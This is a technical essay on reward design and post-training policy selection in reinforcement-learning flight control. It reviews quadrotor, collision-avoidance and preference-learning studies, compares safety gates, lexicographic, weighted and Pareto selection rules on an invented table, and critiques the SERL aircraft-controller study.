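Lagos Suarez, Saradagi and colleagues (2026), in *A Heuristic Approach for Performance Tuning in RL-based Quadrotor Control*, propose rules for adjusting a reward so that the policy responds faster or more slowly. Their task is to fly a simulated 33-gram quadrotor to a point and hover there. In the baseline version, the reward for horizontal position at each step is:

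0.25 · (0.6·e^(−0.5d²) + 0.4·e^(−20d²))

Here d is the distance from the target in metres. The first exponential is wide and rewards the drone for approaching from far away. The second is close to zero until the drone is within about half a metre, so it rewards final accuracy. To get a faster, "acrobatic" policy, Lagos Suarez and colleagues raised the 0.5 to 4, reduced the reward for flying slowly and relaxed the speed limit. Other terms reward surviving and holding the right attitude, and the last term penalises the squared change in command.

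The reward has no crash penalty. Instead, a training episode ends when the drone drops within 10 centimetres of the floor, strays more than 3 metres from the target, or exceeds a limit on speed or rotation. The drone then loses the reward it could still have earned, up to 0.8 points per step. In the same situation, flying too fast therefore loses the drone as much reward as hitting the floor. This may suit training, where the aim is to keep the drone away from states that lead to trouble, but in service a crash is plainly worse than flying too fast.

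The slow "inspection" policy is another example of how hard it is to infer a policy's intended behavior from its reward weights. Lagos Suarez and colleagues meant it to fly the most gently, so they cut its speed limit to a quarter of the baseline's and its rotation limit to about a fifth. Yet they also gave it the lowest penalty on changes of command, a fifth of the baseline's, because combining tight rotation limits with a heavy penalty leaves the drone hovering well away from its target.

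In 100 simulated ten-second trials, the acrobatic policy settled fastest and the inspection policy slowest, as intended. Final errors stayed within 2%. Lagos Suarez and colleagues measured settling time, overshoot and final error, but did not compare crash rates or fly a real drone. Their results therefore support using the rules to tune speed of response, but not yet to tune safety.

Their three policies also cannot be compared by return, because each was trained on its own reward, with maximum scores of 0.78, 0.80 and 0.86 points per step. An engineer choosing among candidates trained on different rewards has to evaluate them all with one of those rewards, or with a weighted score applied after training.

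### Tuning against outside safety measures

In *Reward Function Optimization of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Collision Avoidance System* (2022), Cone, Owen and colleagues searched automatically for reward weights. Their network advises an aircraft when to turn, climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. They compared it with ACAS Xu, which looks up the best manoeuvre for a large uncrewed aircraft in precomputed tables. The reward penalises coming too close to the other aircraft (a near-collision), issuing an alert, reversing a manoeuvre and ending an alert. Cone and colleagues fixed the near-collision penalty at 1 and searched for the other three.

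For each set of weights, they trained three networks, which took six hours. They tested each network for about two hours on 1,000 processor cores, using 50,000 simulated encounters. In half of these, the aircraft would come too close if neither manoeuvred. The search program then used the results to estimate which weights to try next. After 147 rounds, they chose a set and tested its best network against one trained with the original weights:

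| System | Near-collisions | Alerts | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, original weights | 0.62% | 16.0% | 1.87% |
| Network, tuned weights | 0.24% | 21.6% | 0.47% |
| ACAS Xu | 0.10% | 19.5% | 0.29% |

Tuning cut near-collisions by 61%, although the network still had about 2.4 times as many as ACAS Xu. The tuned weights raised the penalty for one near-collision from the equivalent of 100 steps of alerting to about 1,430, so the network alerted more readily. The improvement may be somewhat overstated, since the final test used the same encounters as the tuning.

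This is good evidence that weights matter and that a search can improve them. It also shows that tuning just three weights can take a lot of work and still require judgement. The program compared sets of weights using a single score, which Cone and colleagues built from the rates of near-collisions, alerts and reversals, each measured against the ACAS Xu rate. They gave near-collisions a weight of 0.05 in this score and alerts 0.80, because many networks had avoided collisions by alerting almost all the time. They kept revising these weights as they saw which policies the search favoured. They therefore still had to decide how much each outcome should count relative to the others, but in the score used to judge rewards instead of in the reward itself.

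The same reward weights could also produce very different policies. With one set, the three networks issued alerts in 19%, 32% and 92% of encounters. This instability misled the search program, and Cone and colleagues overrode some of its choices by hand. They discarded two of the five best-scoring sets as unstable and chose among the other three by comparing near-collision, alert and reversal rates. Although they included safety in the reward, they relied on separate safety measurements to set the weights and make the final choice.

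### Learning the reward from human judgements

If people find it hard to write down exchange rates, they may find it easier to say which of two flights they prefer. A program can then fit a reward to their answers. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley-Terry model, is that a person prefers flight 1 to flight 2 with probability:

P = e^(R₁) / (e^(R₁) + e^(R₂))

R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards of the two flights. The program adjusts the reward until these probabilities fit the recorded choices, and training then proceeds as usual. The fitted reward includes a penalty for a crash or a jerky movement, even though the person never states one.

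Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023), in *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour*, applied this idea to simulated fast jets. They fitted the reward as a tree of simple tests, such as whether altitude is below a threshold, so that an engineer could read it. They generated the preferences with hand-written scoring formulas instead of asking pilots, so they could check the learned reward against the formula that produced the preferences.

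In one task, the jet had to chase another aircraft without dropping below an altitude of 50. The scoring formula subtracted 100 points for each step below this limit and 1 point for each unit of error in the distance between the aircraft. From 1,000 comparisons, the program recovered the altitude limit precisely, and a controller guided by the learned reward broke it in 8 of 500 flights. The learned reward was a tree of rules, which made an error easy to find. No rule used a distance below 43.3, although the ideal distance was 20. Performance held up until about 20% of the answers were wrong, which is encouraging for use with real people. However, the altitude rule rested on just four training flights that had gone too low. Without such flights, the program could not have learned from the comparisons how heavily to penalize the worst outcome in the task.

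*Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (Merk, Geles and colleagues, 2025) used a real person's choices to train a quadrotor to fly continuous vertical loops. Five networks estimated the reward, with disagreement among them used to show where the estimate was uncertain. In a test that instead used 1,000 choices generated from a hand-written reward, the policies earned 88% of the return of policies trained directly on that reward, compared with 55% for an earlier preference method. Results varied widely across the three training seeds.

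A human annotator then compared 1,064 pairs of simulated flights and gave 1,000 usable answers. Labelling and training together took 4 hours 43 minutes, far less time than Cone and colleagues' search took. Excluding ties, the annotator's preference matched the hand-written reward's ranking on 561 of 924 pairs, or 60.7%, where guessing would give 50%. Merk and colleagues conclude that the hand-written reward left out qualities that matter to an observer, such as smoothness and timing.

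The figure probably overstates how poor hand-written rewards are in general. The program chose many pairs because its reward networks disagreed on them, and these may have been unusually hard to judge. There was only one annotator, so nobody knows how often a second would have agreed. The hand-written reward was also simple. It rewarded circling, penalised leaving the plane of the loop and lightly penalised high-frequency commands, but had no term for crashes. The annotator's disagreement with it does not show that people would reject a reward that weighted safety carefully.

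The policy trained on human choices flew the loops on a real 220-gram drone, and another learned a vertical figure of eight without a hand-written reward. Merk and colleagues point out a limit of the method that matters for safety. An annotator watching a flight can judge its shape and smoothness but cannot see thrust commands, rotation rates or energy use, so a policy may look good while working the motors hard. Showing these quantities beside the video might help. Rare crashes are a harder problem, because a person comparing 1.25-second clips will almost never see a good policy crash.

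Merk and colleagues did not use the learned reward to choose which checkpoint of the human-trained policy to fly. The annotator chose it.

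## The case for choosing on separate safety measures

Cone and colleagues and Merk and colleagues each spent hours on a reward, but in both studies people then chose the final policy by comparing the trained candidates on something other than that reward. On the second view, this comparison is the method for selecting a policy. Engineers train candidates with whatever rewards work, fly each one on the same test episodes, record return, crashes and roughness separately, and choose by a rule they stated in advance.

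### What a single return hides

A return sums the rewards over a flight, so very different flights can have the same total. *LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared six methods of training policies from recorded data. In one task, a simulated four-legged robot had to run fast without breaking a speed limit. One method earned a normalised reward of 1.0, and three others earned 0.98. The first method's violations were 3.28 times the permitted amount, while those of the other three were between 0.29 and 0.73 times that amount. Choosing on reward alone would have meant accepting more than four times as many violations for a 2% gain in reward.

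*Certified Safety Curation* (2026) found a similar pattern when selecting recorded runs for a policy to learn from. Policies trained on the highest-return runs broke the safety limit on all fifteen tasks. This was partly due to the recordings themselves, since policies trained on randomly chosen runs broke the limit on fourteen. But policies trained on the lowest-return runs were safe on eight, so on those tasks the high-return runs were largely the unsafe ones. Benchmarks of this kind are designed to make reward and safety conflict, and the conflict may be milder in ordinary flight control.

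A success rate, like return, can miss unsafe behavior. *RACE* (2026), a paper on choosing checkpoints for robots, counts a run as successful if the robot reaches a goal state at any point before the time limit, however roughly it gets there. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises against evaluating safe reinforcement learning by final reward alone and recommends reporting task performance and compliance with the safety limits separately.

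### Limits in engineering units

In *One Net to Rule Them All* (2025), a policy flying a real racing quadcopter earned a return of 49.73 while passing 31 gates at an average of 6.38 metres per second. An operator can judge the gate count and speed, but cannot tell from the return alone whether the flight was acceptable. People can likewise set safety limits without knowing the reward function. A servo's data sheet gives the rate of movement it can sustain, a structural engineer knows the load a wing can carry, and an owner can say how many lost drones a year the budget allows.

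Physical measures also let researchers compare policies trained on different rewards, such as the three quadrotor policies of Lagos Suarez and colleagues, because a crash counts the same for all of them.

A set of measured policies can also serve users who want different things. *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the preferred trade-off is hard to predict and can change. For example, a robot should move fast when its battery is full and save energy when it is low. An engineer who fixed one set of weights before training would have to retrain when the preference changed. Some methods build this flexibility into a single policy. The policy in *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes a target return as an input, and adjusting that target lets the same policy meet several different safety limits, whereas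 competing methods train a new policy for each limit.

### Four policies to choose from

The figures in this table are invented. Each policy has flown 200 test episodes, and lower command variation means smoother control.

| Policy | Average return | Crashes | Crash rate | Command variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 950 | 8 | 4% | 0.9 |
| B | 930 | 2 | 1% | 0.5 |
| C | 900 | 0 | 0% | 0.6 |
| D | 890 | 1 | 0.5% | 0.1 |

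An engineer who looks only at return picks A. The other rules lead to different choices, even if the crash counts are taken at face value. However, chance could explain the differences between B, C and D.

### Safety gate, then highest return

The engineer sets a limit on each safety measure, discards every policy that exceeds one, and selects the policy with the highest return from the rest. If the limit on crash rate is 1%, the engineer discards policy A and selects policy B. If no policy meets every limit, the engineer selects none.

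Published comparisons commonly favor the method with the highest reward among those that meet a safety limit. Yang and colleagues count a method as safe if its violations stay below the limit, then compare the safe methods by reward. *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark for agents that act on camera images, also highlights the highest reward among methods that stay within the limit. On two of its tasks, that reward came from a policy trained with a simple penalty in the reward, so an engineer can include safety in the reward and still check the trained policy against a separate limit.

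Using a gate means assuming that differences inside the limit do not matter. Yang and colleagues state that how far a method falls below the limit has no bearing on whether it counts as safe. A small change in the results or the limit can therefore switch the choice. If B had crashed once more, its rate would be 1.5% and the engineer would choose C. The choice would also switch to C if the limit were "below 1%" instead of "at most 1%". In Yang and colleagues' results for a swimming robot, two methods earned the same reward of 0.51, but one failed with violations at 1.07 times the limit and the other passed at 0.92 times.

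The rule also tends to select policies close to the limit, because a policy that takes more risk can often get a higher return. B, for example, crashes as often as the limit allows. One remedy is to treat nearly equal returns as tied and choose the safest of the tied policies. Yang and colleagues highlight every safe method within 0.05 of the best safe reward. With a tolerance of 35 points in the invented table, B and C would tie, and C would be chosen because it crashes less.

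It also matters whether the limit applies to the average or to every run. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a limit on average cost does not keep every run within it. Suppose the limit is an average of one second per flight outside the flight envelope. A policy that stays inside on 24 flights and spends 20 seconds outside on the next averages 0.8 seconds, so it passes. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), whose tests include quadrotors, uses a stricter definition, under which an episode is safe only if every state in it satisfies every constraint. The study also reports the largest single violation.

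### Lexicographic order

Under a lexicographic rule, the engineer ranks the measures by importance, compares policies on the first, and moves to the next only to break a tie. If crashes rank first, C wins outright, so the engineer doesn't need the other columns.

Ranking the safety measures settles conflicts that equal limits cannot. Suppose the engineer demands no crashes and a command variation of at most 0.3. C fails on variation and D fails on crashes, so no policy passes. Ranking crashes first selects C, while ranking smoothness first selects D. *LPPG-RL* (2025) makes the same argument for training, using lane changing as an example. It argues that no solution exists when unordered constraints conflict, but that ranking them with safety first still produces one.

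The drawback of this ranking is that lower measures count only when policies tie on the higher ones. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) states the assumption that the smallest gain on the first measure outweighs a large gain on the second. C would still beat D if C's return were 300 instead of 900, solely because of a difference of one crash in 200 flights. A drone that never takes off would do as well as C on crashes. If the first measure is continuous, such as command variation, exact ties almost never happen, so the remaining measures almost never affect the choice.

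Engineers usually soften the rule by treating all policies within a limit as tied. El Hariry and colleagues do something similar when they put survival before tracking error. In the invented table, B, C and D tie if crash rates up to 1% count as equal, and D is selected if smoothness is the next measure. The softened rule is a series of gates, so a policy just outside a limit is still rejected even if it is barely worse than one just inside.

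The choice between a gate and a strict order also changes which method is selected on Yang and colleagues' simulated drone task. A gate selects the method with the highest reward, 0.58, because its violations were within the limit, at 0.60 times the allowed level. A strict order selects another method, which had a reward of 0.48 but no recorded violations. These figures are averages over several policies trained with each method, but the same comparison can be made between single policies.

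### Weighted score

The engineer can also combine the columns into one number after testing:

score = return − 2,000 × crash rate − 100 × command variation

Policy A scores 780, B 860, C 840 and D 870, so D ranks first despite having the lowest return. The formula has the same structure as a reward with safety penalties, but the engineer applies it to trained policies and can change the weights without retraining them.

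A weighted score assumes that enough return can make up for any crash rate. It also requires weights that someone can justify. Here one crash deducts 2,000 points, slightly more than two good flights earn, and the table provides no way to judge whether that penalty is right. The result is also sensitive to the weights. If the weight on variation falls below 75, B scores highest. If it stays at 100 and the weight on crashes rises above 8,000, C scores highest.

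Weights can also mislead because their effect depends on the scale of each term. *Integrated Noise and Safety Management in UAM* (2025) trained policies for simulated urban air traffic. One was trained with a weight of 0.95 on keeping aircraft apart and 0.05 on saving energy, but this does not mean that separation mattered nineteen times as much. The study also trained a policy on each objective alone and used the results to interpret the policies trained on a mix of objectives. This is good practice because it shows how much each measure can change before anyone puts a weight on it.

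A weighted score can also miss the best policy that meets a limit. Suppose the only candidates are A, C and a new policy E, with a return of 915 and four crashes, and the limit on crashes is 2%. A gate selects E. With a penalty below 1,250 points per crash, the weighted score favours A, and above 1,250 it favours C. No penalty favours E. Raising the crash penalty until the winner meets the limit does work here, but the choice jumps from A to C and gives up 15 points of return. (Alternating between A and C would average 925 points at the same 2% crash rate, which beats E, but it would mean knowingly flying the 4% policy half the time.)

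Yang and colleagues offer seemingly stronger evidence against weights, but it has little bearing on using weights to choose among existing policies. They trained a simulated car on three objectives in order of priority: avoiding crashes, keeping to the speed limit, and earning reward. For comparison, they trained it on a weighted sum, with crash weights of 10, 100, 1,000 and 5,000. The ordered method met both safety limits, while none of the four weights gave a satisfactory policy. However, the ordered method also uses penalty weights, which it raises automatically whenever violations exceed the limit, so much of its advantage may come from adjusting the weights during training.

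### The Pareto set

One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The Pareto set contains the policies that no other candidate dominates. All four policies are in this set. A has the highest return, C has the fewest crashes, and D has the smoothest control. B has a higher return than C or D and fewer crashes than A. Without the smoothness column, D would drop out of the set because C has a higher return and fewer crashes.

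Finding the Pareto set requires agreement on what to measure, but no weights or limits. The set doesn't determine which of its policies to choose, and it grows quickly with the number of measures. If two policies differ at random on unrelated measures, the chance that the first beats the second on every measure is 1 in 8 with three measures and 1 in 64 with six.

In *MO-Playground*, Janwani, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) show how large the set of policies can become. They trained policies for a simulated humanoid robot on six objectives: following a commanded body motion, following joint positions, swinging the arms, keeping the arms rigid, saving energy and moving smoothly. Rather than train each policy separately, they trained a second network that takes six weights and outputs the corresponding policy. Training took 2 hours 11 minutes, and they then plotted 30,720 policies. The plots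 showed that policies with swinging arms walked faster and used less energy than those with rigid arms. A single weighted reward would probably have hidden this.

Janwani and colleagues acknowledge that the objectives must be known before training and that their method misses policies positioned like E because it trains on weighted sums. Their set also deliberately includes policies that serve one objective alone, even when these are useless, as when a robot saves the most energy by standing still. A likewise stays in the invented set despite a 4% crash rate. Engineers can avoid this by applying a gate first and then examining the Pareto set of the policies that pass.

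With a 1% gate, the operator would compare B, C and D. Choosing C over B gives up 30 points of return and makes control slightly rougher, but avoids two crashes in 200 flights. The operator still has to decide how much return to give up to avoid a crash, as with a weighted reward. The best argument for keeping the measures separate is that the operator makes this decision knowing what each policy offers, while an engineer who sets reward weights before training has to make it without knowing the options.

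### Selection inside an evolving population

In evolutionary methods, the selection rule decides which policies become parents in every generation. Suppose a program keeps two of the four policies. It keeps A and B if it selects by return, C and D if it selects by fewest crashes, D and B if it uses the weighted score, and B and C if it applies the 1% gate. A small change in the rule therefore affects every later candidate. Gavra and van Kampen used such a weighted score for their aircraft, adding smoothness to return.

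The Pareto set alone cannot narrow this population, because it includes all four policies. NSGA-II, a widely used algorithm, sorts policies into layers, starting with the undominated ones, then those that only the first layer dominates, and so on. When it has room for only part of a layer, it keeps the policies that differ most from their neighbours. *Evolved Neuromorphic Control for High Speed Divergence-based Landings of MAVs* (2020) used NSGA-II to evolve landing controllers for very small drones on four objectives: landing time, final height, final vertical speed and network activity.

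Repeated selection can also preserve policies that scored well only because they had one easy test. The landing program therefore retested surviving parents in every generation with new noise, delays and motor responses. Each finalist then made 250 landings in randomised conditions.

Outside aviation, *Robust Dynamic Material Handling via Adaptive Constrained Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2025) evolves policies that schedule the movement of materials. It ranks policies on both reward and penalties for broken constraints, and compares only those that faced the same training problem, so a policy gains nothing from drawing an easy one. Each policy's influence on the next generation depends on its rank, so a single huge reward cannot dominate.

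### Who should set the limits

Researchers usually choose safety limits that make their comparisons informative. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) explains that they usually scale the limits to each task's difficulty. When the study applied a single limit of 20 to six tasks, returns on two of them fell to near zero for every method. Scaling the limit is sensible for a benchmark but wrong for a real vehicle. If a task is hard to fly safely, that may be a reason not to fly it, but it doesn't justify accepting more crashes.

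For a real vehicle, the limit should come from whoever knows the harm or bears it. The servo and airframe engineers should set the limits on wear and load. The owner can decide how many drones to risk over an empty field, and a film crew may reasonably give up speed for smooth control. Users can choose their own trade-offs for these losses because they bear them. People on the ground have not chosen the risk, so an operator should not be free to relax the limit on crashes over a street. A regulator should set that limit, or someone in the organisation who can refuse a flight and does not benefit from higher return.

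Whoever sets the limits should do so before seeing the results. Otherwise, an engineer who likes A can raise the crash limit to 4% and report that A passed. The limit should also relate to actual use. If each episode in the invented example lasts 20 seconds, a 1% crash rate means 1.8 crashes per flight hour. That limit may be useful for narrowing down candidates, but it is far too high for approval.

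A gate also involves value judgements. It gives B's first two crashes no weight, but rejects B for a third, however much return is lost. This makes sense where harm rises sharply at a threshold, as when a load breaks a wing or a servo overheats. Crashes have no such natural threshold, because each additional crash adds harm. For crashes, a gate works best as an outer limit, with the person choosing still able to see how often each policy that passes has crashed.

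### When training has produced no safe policy

Measuring safety separately cannot replace training for it, because selection can only choose among the policies that training produced. If all the candidates crash in 10% of flights, even the best of them is unacceptable. A minimum safety threshold would at least reject them all, whereas ranking by return always selects one.

Whether more candidates would help depends on why the present ones fail. If each training run independently has a probability p of producing an acceptable policy, the chance of getting at least one from k runs is:

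1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each training run independently has a 10% chance of producing a safe policy, twenty runs have an 88% chance of producing at least one. If the chance per run is 0.1%, that falls to 2%. More seeds therefore help when safety varies by chance between runs, but do little when every run fails for the same reason, such as a reward that does not account for chattering or training flights that never include gusts.

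In that case the engineer needs candidates that differ in the relevant respect. *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025) gives an example from simulated drone racing. Drones trained alone with a dense reward, which gives frequent feedback, never succeeded on a figure-eight track with obstacles. Those trained with a sparse reward, which gives only occasional feedback, succeeded in 98% of runs. An engineer could have found a good policy by selecting from drones trained with both rewards, but probably not by selecting from a hundred seeds of the dense reward. On a more complex track with obstacles, neither reward produced any successful runs, so choosing between them would not have helped.

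New candidates can sometimes be built from existing policies instead of trained from scratch. *Post Hoc Extraction of Pareto Fronts for Continuous Control* (2026) starts from specialist policies, each trained for a single objective such as speed or energy efficiency, and reuses their critics and recorded data to train policies that balance the objectives. On five simulated tasks, this gave a range of trade-offs comparable to those of established methods, with 0.001% as much new simulation. The method can produce policies between a fast one and a stable one, provided the stable one already exists.

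## A study of aircraft controllers selected for smoothness

In 2024 Gavra and van Kampen, of Delft University of Technology, published the Citation study that earlier examples drew on. Their method, safety-informed evolutionary reinforcement learning (SERL), evolves a population of policies while the TD3 algorithm trains one more. In the main experiment the program selected policies on total reward alone, and in a second experiment it added the smoothness score S_m to the total reward. The population of 50 flew smoothly under either rule, but the population of 10 tracked its commands less well when the score included smoothness.

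### One generation of the search

SERL descends from a method that Khadka and Tumer introduced in 2018, in which an evolving population regularly receives a copy of a policy trained by an actor-critic algorithm. Bodnar and colleagues revised that method in 2020 so that children would behave more like their parents. Gavra and van Kampen then switched the actor-critic algorithm to TD3 and brought the aircraft's limits into the mutation step. Each generation runs as follows:

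1. Every policy flies several training episodes, ten in the population of 10 and five in the population of 50. Its total reward is its fitness.
2. The fittest 30% of the small population, or 20% of the large one, become the elite. This means three policies or ten. Repeated contests between three policies decide which others survive.
3. Pairs of elite policies produce children, which replace the weakest policies.
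4. The program adds random noise to the weights of policies outside the elite.
5. The TD3 policy, which learns from recordings of the whole population's flights, overwrites the least fit policy.

Mixing the weights of two neural networks can produce a child that flies like neither parent. SERL instead copies one parent and trains the copy on states from both parents' flights. In each state the child learns to imitate whichever parent's command the critic rates higher. The program also favours pairs of parents that act differently, to keep the population varied. The child's training minimises the average over these states of:

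|a|² + |a − aₚ|²

Here a is the child's command and aₚ is the command of the higher-rated parent. The first term penalises large deflections, and the second rewards imitation. As printed, the sum is smallest when a = aₚ/2, so a perfectly trained child would move the control surfaces half as far as its parent. The software may give the first term less weight, but that term pushes children towards gentler control at any weight.

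### Mutation near the aircraft's limits

Some weights in a network barely affect its commands, while a small change to others can ruin the policy. SERL therefore scales the noise for each weight w:

new w = old w + ε, with ε drawn from N(0, σ/s)

s = √( Σₐ ( Σᵢ ∂uₐ(xᵢ)/∂w )² )

N is the normal distribution, and σ sets the overall strength of mutation. The sensitivity s measures how much the weight affects the commands uₐ to the three control surfaces in a sample of states xᵢ. Weights that affect the commands more are likely to change less.

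The mutation is "safety-informed" because the program samples its states from moments when the aircraft was entering or already in a dangerous region, with an angle of attack of at least 11° or a roll angle of at least 60° to either side. Mutation then makes the smallest changes to the weights that matter most near a stall or in a steep bank.

Gavra and van Kampen state that this scaling discourages unsafe exploration without prohibiting it, so the resulting policies have no safety guarantee. The scaling also preserves the parent policy's response near the limits, good or bad, so a policy that recovers poorly from a steep bank will tend to pass that fault on to its offspring.

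Another weakness of the formula is that it adds up a weight's effects across states before squaring them, so opposite effects can cancel. For example, a weight that makes the ailerons oppose a steep bank moves them one way in a right bank and the other way in a left bank. If the sample contains equal numbers of both, the program may change the weight a lot even though it matters in all of those states.

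To test the mutation, Gavra and van Kampen trained three populations of 10 that differed only in this step. One used the near-limit states, one used the same scaling with ordinary states, and one added unscaled noise. The population that used near-limit states reached the highest average return, and its best policy beat the best one from the population that used ordinary states. But the comparison seems to rest on one training run per method, so the difference could partly be due to chance. The article also compares the methods by return, which does not show whether the children spent less time near a stall. The thesis on which the article is based did measure how each kind of mutation changed the number of near-limit states.

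### Crashes in the reward, smoothness outside it

The crash penalty is 20 points per lost step, so a crash halfway through an episode loses ten times as many points as the worst possible tracking throughout. (The article reports 200 steps per episode, although 100 commands a second would make 2,000, but the ratio is ten either way.) Only a crash in the last second loses fewer points than a full episode of the worst tracking.

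This reward does not penalise moving the control surfaces. The simulated aircraft also responds too slowly to follow a rapidly oscillating command, so the oscillation hardly affects the tracking error. A policy could therefore oscillate its controls constantly and lose almost no reward.

### Ten test conditions

Gavra and van Kampen trained the policies on an undamaged aircraft, then tested them in ten conditions, with 30 flights of 80 seconds per condition. They gave every controller the same commands. They took the faults from a 2022 study by Dally and van Kampen, who had trained a SAC controller for the same type of aircraft.

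The tracking score averages the errors in pitch, roll and sideslip after dividing each by a typical range, so 1° of sideslip error counts as much as 25° of pitch error. The last column compares the best policy from the population of 50 with a TD3 policy trained alone. "Significant" means p < 0.05, where p is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two policies' true averages were equal.

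| Condition | Change from training | Population of 50 against TD3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | None | Lower error |
| Iced wings | Maximum angle of attack 30% lower, more drag | Lower error, significant |
| Shifted centre of gravity | 0.25 m further back | Lower error, significant |
| Limited aileron | At most 1° either way | 45% lower error, significant |
| Limited elevator | At most 2.5° either way | Lower error, significant |
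| Broken elevator | 30% of normal effect | 6.4% lower error, p = 0.1 |
| Jammed rudder | Stuck at 15° | TD3 better by 6.1%, significant |
| High speed | 150 m/s instead of 90 | Lower error |
| High altitude | 10,000 m instead of 2,000 | Lower error |
| Noise and gust | Sensor noise, 3-second vertical gust | Lower error |

Gentle control can help with a fault, as the limited-aileron case shows. The population's best policy kept its aileron commands within 1° and tracked roll and sideslip as accurately as on the undamaged aircraft. The TD3 policy had learned to use large deflections. When the target roll changed from 3° to −3°, it commanded nearly 10° of aileron, but the aileron could deflect only 1°.

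High speed caused a similar problem. At 150 metres per second, the air pressure on the control surfaces is about 2.8 times as high as at 90, so each deflection has a stronger effect. The TD3 policy's error rose 35% from its nominal level, while neither population's error increased.

With the rudder jammed, TD3 had a lower error than the population of 50, even though only the population acted to correct the sideslip. Gavra and van Kampen suggest that a blocked control removes much of the population's useful variety. They also suggest that TD3's rudder and aileron commands were more closely linked. They tested neither explanation.

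### What "nine out of ten" means

The abstract claims better tracking than TD3 in nine of the ten conditions, all but the jammed rudder. That count includes the broken elevator, where the difference was not significant. The conclusion is less accurate, because it claims significantly higher fault tolerance in five of six faults and the results support only four.

For the high-speed, high-altitude and gust conditions, the text compares each controller with its own nominal performance and reports no significance test between controllers. At high altitude, the population's error rose by 60% and TD3's by 31%, so the population tracked better than TD3 there only if its nominal error was at least 18% lower.

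A larger problem is that Gavra and van Kampen evidently picked the population's best policy separately for each condition, after seeing how the candidates flew in it, while the single TD3 policy had to fly all ten conditions. They refer to "the identified champion for each case", and they remark that the champion in the gust test was the same policy as in nominal flight, unlike in the fault tests.

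Choosing the best of the 50 policies could by itself produce a large advantage. If the policies' tracking errors had a standard deviation of 10% and an average equal to TD3's, the best policy would have an error about 22% lower than TD3's, even though the typical policy would be no better. Some of that lead would be luck if the same flights were used to choose the best policy and to score it.

The advantage is real in the sense that a population may contain a policy that handles a particular fault well, but to benefit from it in flight, the aircraft would have to recognise the fault and switch to the right policy. Gavra and van Kampen's article lists this as future work, and the thesis behind it includes a proof of concept in which a program estimates the aircraft's behaviour during flight and switches between policies after the centre of gravity suddenly moves. A fairer test of the policies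 themselves would be to select one champion in nominal flight and keep it for all ten conditions, or to select from several TD3 policies too. Five TD3 runs use as many training steps as one population of 50.

The gains with the limited aileron are too large to attribute to this choice, especially since the recorded commands show why they occurred. The overall count of nine wins is much weaker evidence that SERL produces a better controller.

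The article gives no crash rates for any of the ten conditions. It states only that no policy ended an episode early after training. The nominal returns support this. TD3's return had a standard deviation of 21.3, and if that figure covers the usual 30 flights, even one crash a tenth of a second before the end would have raised it to at least 36. But for the damaged aircraft, the article gives tracking errors and doesn't explain how a crashed flight would be averaged in, so a reader can't tell whether the policy with the lowest error was also the least likely to crash.

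### How selecting for smoothness backfired

An engineer choosing by return would have picked TD3, which had the highest return, at −78.9 ± 21.3. Over a 20-second episode, that equals the penalty for a constant pitch error of about 3.5° with perfect roll and sideslip. TD3's smoothness score was −1,500 ± 123, where 0 is the smoothest possible. The population of 50 had an average smoothness score of −5 ± 1 and a return similar to those of the more heavily smoothed TD3 policies.

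TD3's top return seems inconsistent with the abstract, which implies that the population tracked better even in nominal flight. This may be because a degree of sideslip counts as much as 4° of pitch error in the reward but 25° in the test score. The test flights were also four times as long. Different controllers did better on the two scores, even though both scores use the same three tracking errors.

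Gavra and van Kampen also plot the best policy's return against the average smoothness of its population, so the two values for the population of 50 need not come from the same policy. The recorded test flights partly make up for this, because in them the TD3 policies are at least ten times rougher than the champions.

In the second experiment, the program ranked policies by fitness, the sum of a policy's total reward (its return) and its smoothness score. TD3's fitness would then be about −1,579. A policy with a smoothness score of −5 would rank above it with any return above −1,574, on a scale where the worst possible tracking gives −2,000. A constant in the smoothness formula was meant to make the two scores comparable, but TD3's smoothness score was 19 times as large as its return. The smoothness score lowered TD3's fitness as much as a crash three-quarters of a second before the end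 of the episode would.

The TD3 policies therefore kept losing the selection contests. This seriously harmed the population of 10, because TD3 drove most of its early progress. Under selection on reward alone, TD3's share of places in the elite rose to 25% by the middle of training and then slowly fell. In the conference version of the study, Gavra and van Kampen explain that selecting for smoothness removed the policies that should have guided the search. The population became smoother, but its best return fell and its results varied more.

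They partly corrected this by training the TD3 policy with CAPS, which penalises abrupt changes in command. TD3 then produced smoother policies that could survive selection. The population of 50 did not need CAPS, because it was large enough to give crossover and mutation sufficient variety. Adding smoothness to the fitness did not make its policies smoother, since they were already smooth.

This result is stronger evidence for measuring smoothness than for selecting on it in every generation. TD3's return did not reveal how rough its commands were, so an engineer needed to measure smoothness separately. But a rough policy can still be a useful parent, and removing it early can do more harm than rejecting it at the end. A smaller weight on smoothness might have kept TD3 in the population long enough for the other policies to learn from it, but Gavra and van Kampen report no trials of other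 weights.

### Why the evolved policies were smooth

Gavra and van Kampen trace the rough commands to three conditions acting together. A neural network can represent very rapid changes in command. The simulated aircraft filters these changes out, so they don't lower the reward. TD3 also explores by adding random noise to its commands, so it learns from flights with jittery commands. Evolution explores by changing a policy's weights between flights and adds no noise during them.

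The conference version by Gavra and van Kampen calls the last part of this explanation a hypothesis, while the journal article says the second experiment validated it. The evidence is suggestive, but the controllers also differed in other ways. The TD3 policy trained alone had larger layers, a different activation function (the rule that turns each artificial neuron's input into its output) and a learning rate 23 times that of the population of 50. Crossover also penalised large deflections directly. The journal article describes this penalty as a way to keep training working properly, but the conference version says it makes policies less aggressive.

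The reported averages suggest that these differences mattered. By the end of training, the few rough policies left in the population of 50 were recent copies of its own TD3 policy. A single copy scoring −1,500 would have pulled the average down to −30 or lower. Because the average was −5, the TD3 policy trained inside the population must have been far smoother than the one trained alone, although both explored with noisy commands. The cause could be cleaner training data, since most of the recordings came from policies that flew without noise, or it could be the different network and settings. Separating these causes would require training TD3 alone with the population's network and learning rate.

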